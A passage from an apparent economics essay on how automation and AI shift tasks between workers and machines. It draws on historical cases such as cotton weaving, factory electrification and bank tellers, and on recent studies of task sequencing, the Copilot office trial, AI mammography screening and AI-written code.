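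Automating one task can make the next a better target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a piece of cloth takes 80 hours of spinning and 20 of weaving. A loom that halves the weaving time saves 10 hours out of 100. If machines cut the spinning to 5 hours, the loom still saves 10 hours per piece, but now out of 25, and cheaper cloth sells in far larger quantities. Britain's raw cotton imports grew from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, so a loom maker could spread the cost of development over many more pieces. Each hour saved is also worth more while weavers are scarce and well paid, so the scarcity that raises workers' pay also raises the reward for inventing a replacement. The O-ring model leaves out this incentive because it takes the quality of the available machine as given.

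The timing supports the claim about quantity better than the claim about pay. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, when weavers were prospering, but in the first decade of the 1800s it was still hardly faster than a handloom. Piece rates for weaving were already falling soon after 1800, when nearly all weaving was done by hand. Weaving was easy to learn, so competition from newcomers probably cut much of the weavers' high pay before the power loom did. Workers in a bottleneck job benefit from it only as long as other people can't easily enter it.

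Rosenberg's evidence on strikes better supports the idea that employers turn to machines when workers have a strong bargaining position. The men who ran the spinning mules were skilled, independent and hard to replace. When they went on strike, a delegation of Manchester manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and in 1825 he invented a mule that ran largely by itself. The boiler manufacturer William Fairbairn developed a riveting machine after his employees stopped work. With it, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy used to fix in a twelve-hour day. Much of this evidence comes from inventors and employers, who may have blamed strikes for machines they wanted anyway.

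### Electric power: small gains until factories changed

Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines to suit the shafts rather than the order of the work.

The economic historian Paul David wrote in 1990 that the first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the drive shafts and the layout. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them remove the shafts, arrange machines in the order of the work, build on one floor,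 and stop one machine without stopping the rest. David linked the spread of motors to about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, cite David's work as an example of co-invention, meaning the new equipment, processes and ways of organizing that users have to develop before they benefit from a technology. Electrification is weak evidence about who keeps which task, since the obstacle was the building and its shafts, but it is good evidence on timing. A company that gives one worker's task to AI and keeps the same approvals and hand-offs may benefit as little as the factories that electrified early, and its results would be a poor guide to what a redesigned company could do.

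Barcode scanning had a similar delay for a different reason. An Ohio supermarket scanned the first grocery item in 1974. But a scanner saved a store little until manufacturers printed codes on most packages, and manufacturers had little reason to print them until many stores had scanners.

Heavy spending on technology does not remove the need to redesign work. In the 1980s General Motors spent around $50 billion on advanced technology for its plants, as Kochan, Helper and colleagues (2020) recount in *Interdependence of Technology and Work Systems*. Its robots often stood idle or under repair, and at the end of the decade it was still the highest-cost carmaker in America. Meanwhile, Toyota took over management of a closed General Motors plant in Fremont, California, through a joint venture called NUMMI. It rehired largely the same workforce, with the same union leaders, and added little new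 technology. Within two years the plant had the highest productivity and quality in the country.

One plant could be an exception, but an international study of assembly plants also found that the most automated plants were not the most productive. The best results came from plants that combined flexible automation with flexible work and supportive personnel policies. Unlike the robots of the 1980s, people could adapt when products varied. Whether this advantage would protect people today depends on whether AI systems can adapt too.

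### Cash machines and bank tellers

The usual source for the bank-teller example of expanding demand is Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). According to figures that Econlife (2015) takes from the article, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, which fell from 20 to 13 in the average urban market between 1988 and 2004, by Bessen's count. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply about 7 percent fewer urban tellers, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Cheaper branches were probably not the only reason for the expansion, because state governments and Congress also relaxed limits on where banks could open them.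 The tellers who stayed spent less time counting cash and more on customers' other needs.

The later figures are much worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 13 percent fewer by 2035. The bureau's earlier forecast, for 2016 to 2026, was a loss of 41,800 jobs, or 8.3 percent, which implies about 504,000 tellers in 2016. By 2025 the number had fallen by about a third, four times the decline forecast for the whole decade.

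In Fortune (2026), the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard explains the difference between the two periods. The cash machine automated a task, while mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank. The share of customers who used branches as their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. Tellers' remaining work, such as answering questions and suggesting a savings account, had depended on customers coming in for something else, so doing it well no longer mattered once customers stopped coming.

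This explanation fits the long run better than the first years of the decline. The official estimate of full-time tellers, available on FRED, peaked at 342,000 in 2007 and fell to 209,000 by 2017. Yet Brookings reports slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. The estimate comes from a survey and fluctuates from year to year, but a fall of almost 40 percent is too large to be only noise. Banks seem to have cut tellers within their branches for years before they closed many branches. The 2008 financial crisis probably also contributed.

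### One technology on two floors of a bank

The number of tellers doesn't show how banks divided the remaining work. Autor, Levy and Murnane studied this in two departments of a large US bank they call Cabot Bank, and summarized the results in the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002). In 1994 the bank began to photograph checks and read the amounts with software. Clerks no longer had to pass paper from desk to desk, because anyone with permission could see any check on a screen.

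Downstairs, the bank processed deposits. Before 1994, one operator removed the staples, typed in the amounts, added them up and traced any errors. Managers split this job into several:

- Preparers removed staples and turned the checks to face the same way, for $9.51 an hour, about 5 percent less than the old operators earned.
- Keyers typed the amounts that the software could not read. The fastest earned $13.50 an hour.
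- Image balancers traced errors on a screen, for about $11 an hour, roughly 10 percent more than the old operators.

The department went from 67 workers per million checks to 53.

Upstairs, clerks handled the roughly 3 percent of checks that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stopped payments and doubtful signatures. Their jobs had been narrow, and a check could pass through three or four people before it reached someone who could decide what to do. A customer who wrote a check and then stopped it might pay both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee, because different clerks each saw only part of the problem. Managers asked the clerks what irritated them, then made each clerk responsible for all the problems on a set of accounts.

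Rearranging the work cut the department from 650 workers to 530 before the new technology arrived. With check images it needed 470, so about two thirds of the reduction came from rearranging the work. The remaining clerks had more training and more discretion. Between 1993 and 1998, the top of one common pay grade rose from $26,300 to $37,100, while the bottom rose from $17,800 to $18,900. But almost all of the 180 jobs that disappeared had belonged to high school graduates, and the bank began to prefer applicants with some college education.

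The same technology narrowed jobs downstairs and broadened them upstairs because the tasks upstairs were more closely related. Knowing about a stopped payment helps a clerk understand an overdraft on the same account, but removing staples doesn't help anybody type numbers. Once images made hand-offs easy downstairs, there was no other reason to keep the tasks in one job. Garicano and colleagues later described this as the difference between strong and weak bundles. But managers had some choice. The vice president in charge upstairs wanted more interesting jobs, and some other banks bought the same technology and kept their jobs narrow.

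Autor, Levy and Murnane named removing staples from checks as an example of work that machines could not yet do. They were right, but the task could still become unnecessary. In 2003 Congress passed the Check 21 Act, which according to Brookings helped people deposit checks by phone. Bank workers don't have to remove staples from checks deposited this way.

### Workshops and factories in the 1890s

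The US Department of Labor's Hand and Machine Labor study, published in 1899 after five years of work, is the largest historical comparison of tasks in hand and machine production. Its agents paired a producer using traditional methods with a factory making the same article, such as 100 pairs of men's laced shoes. For each producer, they listed every task in order, with the workers, the time and the source of power. Statisticians of the day found the results too complex to aggregate. In *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), Atack, Margo and Rhode digitized the results and traced what became of each hand task in 610 pairs.

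| Hand task's fate in the factory | Share of hand tasks | Share of resulting factory tasks that used steam or water power |
|---|---|---|
| Matched one factory task | 67% | 47% |
| Split into several tasks | 13% | 62% |
| Merged with others into one task | 11% | 81% |
| Several tasks regrouped into several others | 4% | 66% |
| Dropped | 4% | – |
| No hand equivalent (new task) | – | 37% |

On average, factories needed about a seventh of the time that hand producers did. Yet more than half of all factory tasks used neither steam nor water power. People worked between the machines throughout production, as the entrenchment prediction would suggest.

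The merged tasks are the closest thing in the survey to an AI chain. For example, a heavy-duty sewing machine attached a shoe's outer sole and locked its supporting shank in place in one operation, where a shoemaker had used two different awls. Merged tasks were the most likely to use power. They took up 12 percent of the time in hand production and 7 percent of the much shorter time in the factory. Merging neighboring tasks was profitable, but only about one hand task in nine was merged. A machine of the 1890s did one kind of motion, and combining two tasks usually required a new invention.

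Factories also created work. A third of their tasks had no hand equivalent, and about a fifth of these new tasks were supervision, inspection and the like. No single factory worker was responsible for a whole shoe, as a shoemaker had been, so the factory had to pay people to check the work. Atack and colleagues conclude that new tasks raised the demand for labor, because they took up 16 percent of factory time while the dropped tasks had taken only 3 percent of hand time. But factory production took only a seventh as much time, so for every 100 hours of hand production, the factory dropped 3 hours of old tasks and added a little over 2 hours of new ones. At the same output, the new tasks did not make up for the dropped ones. Manufacturing employment grew because output grew enormously.

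The survey followed tasks, not people. Two thirds of the hand tasks had a counterpart in the factory, but the shoemaker who had done them usually did not move there with them. The typical hand worker did two of the listed tasks, while the typical factory worker did one. Blacksmiths turned to repairs or went out of business, and by the end of the century the manufacturing census no longer listed them. A later paper, Atack, Margo and Rhode's *Deskilling*, attributes only 7 to 15 percent of the loss of skill to steam and water power. Much of the rest probably came from dividing the work more finely. An employer can therefore keep people doing a task and still remove most of what made the job good.

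### How long people kept the task

| Case | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaving after mechanized spinning | About 40 years, from 1780 to the 1820s, with good pay for about half of that | Easy entry lowered the pay, then a faster loom replaced the work |
| Running the spinning mule | About 45 years until a self-acting version | Strikes led employers to ask for one |
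| Steam-era layout in electrified factories | About 40 years | A separate motor for each machine |
| Bank tellers after cash machines | More than 20 years of stable or growing numbers | Fewer tellers per branch, then phones that made the visit unnecessary |
| Check-exceptions clerks | At least four years, when the study ended | Unknown |

Only cotton fits the idea that people automate a task because it has become a bottleneck, though the telephone operators come close. Bank tellers lost work because customers no longer needed to visit a branch, so no machine had to become better than a teller at the counter. The Hand and Machine Labor study gives no durations because it compares two methods at about the same date.

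These periods are probably a poor guide to how long people will keep tasks next to the ones AI does. Inventors needed decades to build a loom good enough to replace weavers, and that loom could not take over spinning as well.

Such cases are also a biased sample, because historians write mostly about the bottlenecks that inventors broke. In hindsight, nearly every invention can be said to have relieved some constraint. Rosenberg admitted this, and wrote that historical examples "by themselves prove nothing." A proper test would list the human bottlenecks in many industries at one date and count how many had been automated twenty or forty years later. Adding airline pilots, who have worked beside autopilots for decades, would make entrenchment look more common.

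When the evidence ends matters just as much. Weavers in 1800 and bank tellers in 2002 both seemed to show that automation makes the neighboring human work more valuable. Within a generation, both showed the opposite. The Hand and Machine Labor study is less prone to this problem because its agents chose their pairs without knowing how things would turn out. But they did not choose at random, and they could include only products that some factory already made by machine.

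## What data on the order of tasks show about current AI use

Researchers have only a few years of data on how people use AI, but they can still look for signs of AI chains. If chains save checking time, the tasks AI does should be next to each other in the workflow, and people should use AI for a task more often when they also use it for the neighboring tasks. Demirer and colleagues test both predictions. To do so, they need to know whether AI could do each task, whether people actually use AI for it, and where it comes in the sequence.

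### Putting tasks in order

O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so for each of 872 occupations, Demirer and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5-mini all the tasks and asked for the most reasonable order in which people would do them.

A language model might put tasks side by side because they sound alike, which would create runs of AI work that don't exist. The paper therefore adds a second source, the American Productivity & Quality Center's (APQC) Process Classification Framework. Since 2004, APQC's working groups of practitioners have recorded the activities in business processes in the order people perform them. In an aerospace product recall, for example, people initiate the recall and assess the hazards, then handle communications and report to regulators. The framework mostly covers work such as finance, procurement and human resources.

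Event logs are a third source. As a case moves through an organization, computer systems record each activity and its time, and process mining reconstructs the order of the work from these records. Demirer and colleagues used eight public logs, covering about 216,000 cases of police fines, sepsis care, loan applications and university travel expenses. The logs contain no data on AI use, so the researchers used them only to check the language model.

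For the check, GPT-5-mini had to put shuffled lists of activities back in order. It ordered 70 percent of neighboring pairs correctly in the APQC processes and 68 percent in the event logs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. It recovered the full sequence for 24 percent of the APQC processes. Many errors came from terse labels. In one expense process, for example, the model put "Request Payment" first, but the label referred to a request the finance system makes near the end. O\*NET describes tasks more fully, so the model may do better there, but no record of the true order exists to confirm it.

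### What counts as AI use

The paper measures exposure with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, and counts a task as exposed even if AI would need additional software to speed it up. It measures actual use with an early edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. The paper counts a task as done by AI if the dataset has usable conversations about it, and as human work otherwise.

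These labels both understate and overstate AI use. Anthropic linked conversations to 3,364 tasks. For 1,066 of them, it could not classify the conversations or withheld the details for privacy, and Demirer and colleagues count those tasks as human work. Mouchel and colleagues point out that people may also use a different AI system for a task. However, making photographic records, a task of geological technicians, is labeled as AI work, although a chatbot cannot operate a camera.

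The APQC processes have no such labels, so software matched each activity to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording and copied its labels. Only 15 percent of activities had a close enough match. The rest stayed in the sequence and were counted as neither exposed to AI nor done by it.

| | Occupations (O\*NET) | Business processes (APQC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 872 | 525 |
| Average tasks in each | 20 | 26 |
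| Source of the order | Language model | Practitioners |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 44% | 12% |
| Tasks done by AI | 13% | 4% |

### Runs of AI tasks

Unbroken runs of AI tasks are rarely long. They average 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, which means another AI task directly follows about 31 percent of AI tasks in the occupations and 14 percent in the processes.

Some runs of AI tasks would occur by chance. AI does about two thirds of a computer programmer's tasks, for example, so many of them would be adjacent in any order. Demirer and colleagues therefore shuffled the tasks within each sequence 1,000 times. The real runs were longer than the shuffled ones in both datasets. In the business processes, the shuffled runs averaged 1.09 tasks, so about 8 percent of AI tasks in the shuffled sequences were immediately followed by another.

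The result is less clear for tasks that people do often. The paper repeats the test with twelve stricter definitions of a frequent task. Runs were longer than the shuffled average under eleven definitions, but clearly outside the normal range of the shuffles under only four.

Neighboring tasks also tend to resemble each other, so AI may be good at both. The APQC data rule out the language model as the cause of the clustering, but practitioners also list related activities together. Copying the labels could add to the clustering, because two consecutive activities with similar wording may match the same O\*NET task and get the same label. Shuffling separates such pairs, so the real order would look more clustered than a shuffled one even if nobody used chains.

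### The pull of neighboring tasks

The second test deals with this better by comparing similar tasks in different jobs. O\*NET groups tasks from many occupations under broader activities, such as analyzing research data. AI does this analysis for astronomers and statistical assistants, but not for survey interviewers. If chains matter, AI should do a task more often in jobs where it also does the tasks just before and after it.

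Demirer and colleagues find this pattern among 10,708 tasks. Without adjusting for the type of occupation or activity, a task is 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task before it is, and the same is true of the task after it. The difference falls to between 4 and 6 points when they compare tasks within the same family of occupations or the same activity. In these comparisons, tasks two places away make no reliable difference, as one would expect when most runs of AI tasks contain only one task. Overall, AI does 13 percent of the tasks in the O\*NET data.

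This is the best evidence so far that AI use for a task depends on the tasks next to it, but it is weaker than it looks because each comparison adjusts for either the occupational family or the activity, not both. Astronomers may use AI for more of their work in general than interviewers do, which would produce the same pattern even if chaining tasks together saved nothing.

The association also shrinks to one or two points, often too small to distinguish from zero, when the paper counts only tasks that people mostly hand over to Claude whole, which is the kind of use that chains involve. The data also pool many people's conversations, so the labels on two neighboring tasks may come from users in different companies. The labels don't show that anyone had Claude do both tasks in one go and checked only the final result.

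### Scattered exposure

The third test asks whether people use less AI where the exposed tasks are far apart. Since the data don't include the time it takes to check each task, Demirer and colleagues use a simpler version of their fragmentation index:

1 − (exposed tasks − runs of exposed tasks) / all tasks

If the middle three of the data scientist's five tasks are exposed, they form one run, and the index is 1 − (3 − 1)/5 = 0.6. If the first, third and fifth are exposed instead, there are three runs and the index is 1. The share of exposed tasks is the same in both cases, and the test adjusts for that share.

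Among the 525 business processes, AI does less of the work where exposed tasks are more scattered. Where the index is one standard deviation higher, the share of tasks done by AI is on average 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. That difference in the index is small, equivalent to splitting the same exposed tasks among one or two more runs in a process of average length.

In the 872 occupations, the estimates are also negative but lie between −0.01 and −0.09, and none is statistically significant. They are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Demirer and colleagues think the effect appears only where somebody recorded the order of tasks. That is plausible, because errors in the order make any measure of how tasks are arranged less accurate.

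But the business-process estimate depends on how similar the wording must be to count as a match. The paper uses a minimum similarity of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. At 0.72 the estimate shrinks to −0.11, and at 0.69 it grows to −0.63. It is negative at every cutoff from 0.65 to 0.75, so the direction is more credible than the size.

The simple share of exposed tasks predicts AI use in both datasets. The data don't yet establish Lund and colleagues' claim that scores which treat tasks as independent will "systematically misread which jobs are at risk," though the theory implies it.

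All three tests measure associations at a single point in time. They also hold job boundaries fixed, because Demirer and colleagues judge that too little time has passed for firms to redraw them. The tests can therefore show where people use AI within existing work, but not whether using it for one task later leads people to use it for the next.

### Exposure in a few tasks or in many

Another measure is how unevenly AI exposure is spread across a job's tasks, whatever their order. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) find that higher average exposure lowers a firm's demand for an occupation. Demand falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers shift their effort to the others. To estimate causal effects, they use differences between firms that come from the firms' past hiring ties to universities.

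Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use academic economists as an example. A tool that automates only their expense reports frees time for the rest of their job and may even raise demand for them. But when a technology automates nearly all of a job, as automatic switching did for telephone operators, demand for those workers falls sharply.

This supports the focus mechanism of Gans and Goldfarb, in which freed time makes the remaining tasks more valuable. It does not contradict the chain model, because concentration, unlike fragmentation, does not depend on the order of tasks. If two of a job's ten tasks are fully exposed, exposure is equally concentrated whether those tasks are adjacent or at opposite ends of the job. Hampole and colleagues would predict the same labor demand in both cases, while the chain model predicts more AI use if the tasks are adjacent.

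Hampole and colleagues' exposure measures cover 2010 to 2023, so they mostly reflect machine-learning tools with narrow uses. Workers may have less room to shift their effort to other tasks when a general-purpose AI agent can do those tasks too.

### Delegated and assisted use

The chat data behind the three tests are now old, and people have since begun to delegate more work at once. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 found that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 percent. Assisted use on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, then changed little, from 52 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 53 percent in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

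Much of the delegation has moved to other products. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) compared chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, with its coding agent Claude Code. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also left more decisions to the AI for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The gap remained when the products used the same model, so the way a product organizes the work seems to matter more than the model's ability.

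A single prompt that covers several tasks is closer to a chain than anything in the chat data, because nobody intervenes between the first task and the last, but it doesn't show how carefully the person checked the result. Newer data could make runs of AI-performed tasks easier to find. Anthropic (2026) explained in its March report that Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller requests, which the Index labels as separate tasks. Several neighboring tasks from one session could therefore count as done by AI.

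The same change makes trends hard to interpret. Automated use fell sharply in the March data on programs that call Claude directly, but PPC Land attributes the fall to how the Index classifies workflows.

People stay involved in more valuable work. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as in conversations about tasks from the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as AI assisting people more than displacing them. The finding is consistent with entrenchment, but the data cover only people who chose to work in chat or Cowork.

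Even where AI does a task, most workers may still do it without AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of workers which tasks they use generative AI for. They found that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. They also found that measures based on chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. If so, some neighboring labels in the Claude data reflect general requests for writing or analysis that are unrelated to the occupation's workflow.

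Agent configurations may become a better source on delegation. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) collects "skills", written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a particular task, from the software platform GitHub and compares them with the O\*NET tasks of 748 occupations. Most of the skills come from technically sophisticated early adopters, yet they span nearly the full range of occupations. A skill shows that somebody wanted to delegate a task, but not how often anyone does or which tasks come before and after it.

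### The missing test

A direct test of entrenchment would measure how connected each task is and then track whether AI takes it over. No such study has turned up, though one may exist.

The sequences that Demirer and colleagues built can't do this, even if somebody updated the labels every year. Each task in a sequence has at most two neighbors, whereas AT&T's switchboard was tied to nearly every activity in the company. Event logs capture more of these connections. In the eight logs, 95 percent of activity pairs occurred in the same order in at least four out of five cases, which suggests that the work was mostly sequential. But one activity can regularly follow another without depending on it. The method also counts only the first time an activity occurs in a case, so it leaves out repeated laboratory tests and new rounds of approval, where work is most likely to be reciprocal, with each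 task changing the others.

A study would also have to distinguish entrenchment from a slow cascade, since over a short period connected tasks would move to AI later than isolated ones in either case. It would need to measure how quickly a connected task moves to AI after its neighbors do, compared with an equally exposed task whose neighbors have not moved.

The speed of the change is also in dispute. In *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT, explains why AI's effect on most occupations may come gradually. The chain model instead predicts long pauses and sudden jumps. Companies may already hold records that could settle this. Some event logs note who carried out each activity and when, so they could show when software took over an approval and what happened to the tasks before and after it.

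## Field experiments and deployments in workplaces

Companies that adopt AI early differ from the rest in other ways, so even complete records of who did each task, and when, would not show whether AI caused a change. Field experiments avoid this problem by assigning AI to workers or firms at random. They are informative about interdependence when people could change some of their work alone but needed colleagues' cooperation to change the rest.

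### Email, meetings and shared documents

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, document and meeting software they already used. The researchers asked firms to keep to the random assignment for six months. Microsoft's software recorded what people did and for how long, but not what they wrote.

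Averaged over everyone who got Copilot, time spent on email fell by 1.3 hours a week. The effects were larger for regular users, who opened it in at least half of the weeks:

| | Average before | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 hours a week | 3.6 hours less |
| Blocks of work without email | 26.2 hours a week | 4.0 hours more |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours a week | No clear change |
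| Time to finish a document written alone | 6.6 days | No clear change |
| Time to finish a document with coauthors | 12 days | 3 days less |

Regular Copilot users answered about as many emails as before, in less time. Their meetings did not get shorter, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people mostly changed what they could change by themselves. Workers can reorganize their inboxes alone, but they need everyone's agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. The data also fit another explanation, in which AI makes meetings more useful, people do more in them, and the two effects cancel out. Dillon and colleagues looked for signs of this in the kinds of meetings people attended and found few.

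The results for documents fit the first explanation less well. If people could change only their solitary work, documents with one author should have gained the most, but they showed no measurable gain. The gain was in documents that colleagues also edited. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from less than one day to more than five, but the gain is probably real.

These times run from a document's creation to its completion, so much of the 12 days is waiting. Total time spent in Word did not fall. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people used AI to keep up with their coauthors' edits and unfinished tasks. If so, Copilot sped up hand-offs between people, which it could do because catching up on a colleague's edits requires nothing new from the colleague. The need for other people's consent, which interdependent work often but not always requires, held back the rest.

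Meetings may also have stayed the same because too few colleagues had Copilot. Each firm could buy only 300 licenses, and for the median worker about 12 percent of close coworkers had one. Dillon and colleagues compared workers above and below that median and found no reliable difference between them. But even in the upper half, only 37 percent of close coworkers had Copilot on average, so the comparison provides little evidence about teams in which everyone has it.

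Weak evidence suggests that such teams would behave differently. Average use of Copilot ranged from 6 percent of weeks at one firm to 75 percent at another, and a person's employer predicted their use better than their earlier work habits did. At firms where few people used Copilot, they used it mainly for email, while at firms where many did, a larger share also used it in meetings. Firms also differed in training and management, so this doesn't prove that the meeting tools become more valuable as colleagues adopt them.

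### Replacing one of two people

AI can also take a colleague's place. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in a one-day product-development workshop for several hundred professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants worked with or without AI, either alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial employee. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers leaned toward technical ideas and commercial staff toward commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a mixture.

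In this case AI supplied much of what the partner would have contributed, in work where each person's ideas shape the other's. The second person still helped, since pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the best ideas. A firm might therefore keep the pair when it needs one excellent product but not when it needs fifty adequate ones. The experiment also covered only one day of generating ideas, not the later work of persuading factory, legal and sales staff, where a colleague may be harder to replace.

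A much larger trial, with more at stake, used AI in place of the second radiologist for some mammograms in Swedish breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram separately. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists could also use the software's findings as they read.

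Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, after following the women for about two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

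The 44 percent cut in readings was mostly a result of the reading rule. Double reading takes two readings per scan, and every scan in the trial still went to at least one radiologist, so the cut could not have exceeded 50 percent, however good the software was. A 44 percent cut leaves about 1.12 readings per scan, so roughly one scan in eight still had two readers. The trial is strong evidence that AI can replace most second readings. But it could not show whether the lowest-scoring scans need a first reader, so it is no evidence that radiologists would keep reading them.

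The second reading was also easy to remove. Two radiologists who read separately do not need each other's results, so removing the second reader hardly changes the first reader's work. The rest of the clinic had little to adjust to either. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early analysis of 80,033 women, doctors called back 2.2 percent of the AI group and 2.0 percent of the other group for more tests, and the rate of false alarms was 1.5 percent in both. If AI had doubled the number of women called back, clinics would have needed more appointments and biopsies, which might have used up the time saved on reading.

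Using AI this way also creates some work, because somebody has to notice when new cases differ from old ones and adjust the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation where the software replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32 percent and detection rose by 17.7 percent. The researchers then ran the software on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the software's threshold for raising an alarm.

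If the 44 percent cut applied to every scan, and radiologists spend 36 percent of their time on scans, as the small 2013 study found, it would free about 16 percent of their working time. Whether hospitals would then hire fewer radiologists depends largely on how many more scans they want read.

### Teaching firms to reorganize

Neither the offices nor the screening clinics rebuilt their work around AI. Startups can do so more easily because they have few settled jobs. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested what happens when startups learn how, using a ten-week program for 515 high-growth startups. All of them got technical training, AI credits and access to the most advanced models. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of how companies built around AI organize their workflows, teams and business models, while the others attended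 workshops on general entrepreneurship.

The startups that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, while their demand for labor did not change. Since both groups had the same AI, the difference came from knowing where to use it, knowledge that factories also lacked when they electrified but kept their old drive shafts.

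In the office trial, AI helped most with email, which few other tasks depend on. The startups extended its use to strategy and product development, which affect nearly everything else in a young company. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute gives two examples in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* One startup built a single AI pipeline that classified work, checked it against regulations and priced bids. Without hiring technical staff, it went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers. Another, in field services, turned the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff into a sequence of AI modules.

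That second startup comes as close to an AI chain across several jobs as anything in these experiments. Its founders redesigned all four jobs together, as the chain model predicts for large changes, rather than automating one and waiting to see what happened to the next.

On average, the startups that learned to reorganize wanted as many workers as the others, so the experiment does not show that such changes lead to job losses. But if they employed that many, they needed about half as much labor for each dollar of revenue, and employment would hold up only while sales kept growing. Startups often begin with almost no sales, and the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup gained less than the figure of 1.9 times suggests. Founders also do several jobs themselves and seldom have to persuade a department to give one up, so an established firm that took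 the same course might learn as much but change far less.

### People around AI-written code

AI has taken over writing code faster than almost any other office task. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by the fall of 2025 and later 75 percent, with developers reviewing the result. One complicated code migration went six times as fast as it would have a year earlier.

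AI accounted for 91.3 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind by September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu. But only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous. For the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote central parts themselves.

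The two percentages measure different things. A change counted as autonomous if a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. Describing a feature and asking for one correction would put a change in the autonomous group, but three short messages would put the same change in the other. The cutoff doesn't measure reading, so a person may have reviewed an autonomous change line by line. AI may also do many consecutive tasks between one instruction and the next. The 88 percent is therefore good evidence that people still steer most changes, but little evidence of how much of the work they do.

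Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also concluded that AI had not significantly sped up the laboratory's research from end to end. Research can easily take about as long as before even when coding gets much faster. In a hypothetical project where coding takes 30 percent of the time, making it six times as fast shortens the project by 25 percent. If researchers write code while they wait for a model to train, which can take months, the project may not get any shorter. In that case, computing is the limit, and people can keep directing the research without being the bottleneck.

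Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI has kept progress on its earlier trend when it would otherwise have slowed. Things could also have changed between September and November. The figures describe one company at one date, with no comparison group. Without an earlier value for the 11.9 percent, nobody outside the company can tell how quickly people are giving up the steering.

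### Why short trials find people still in place

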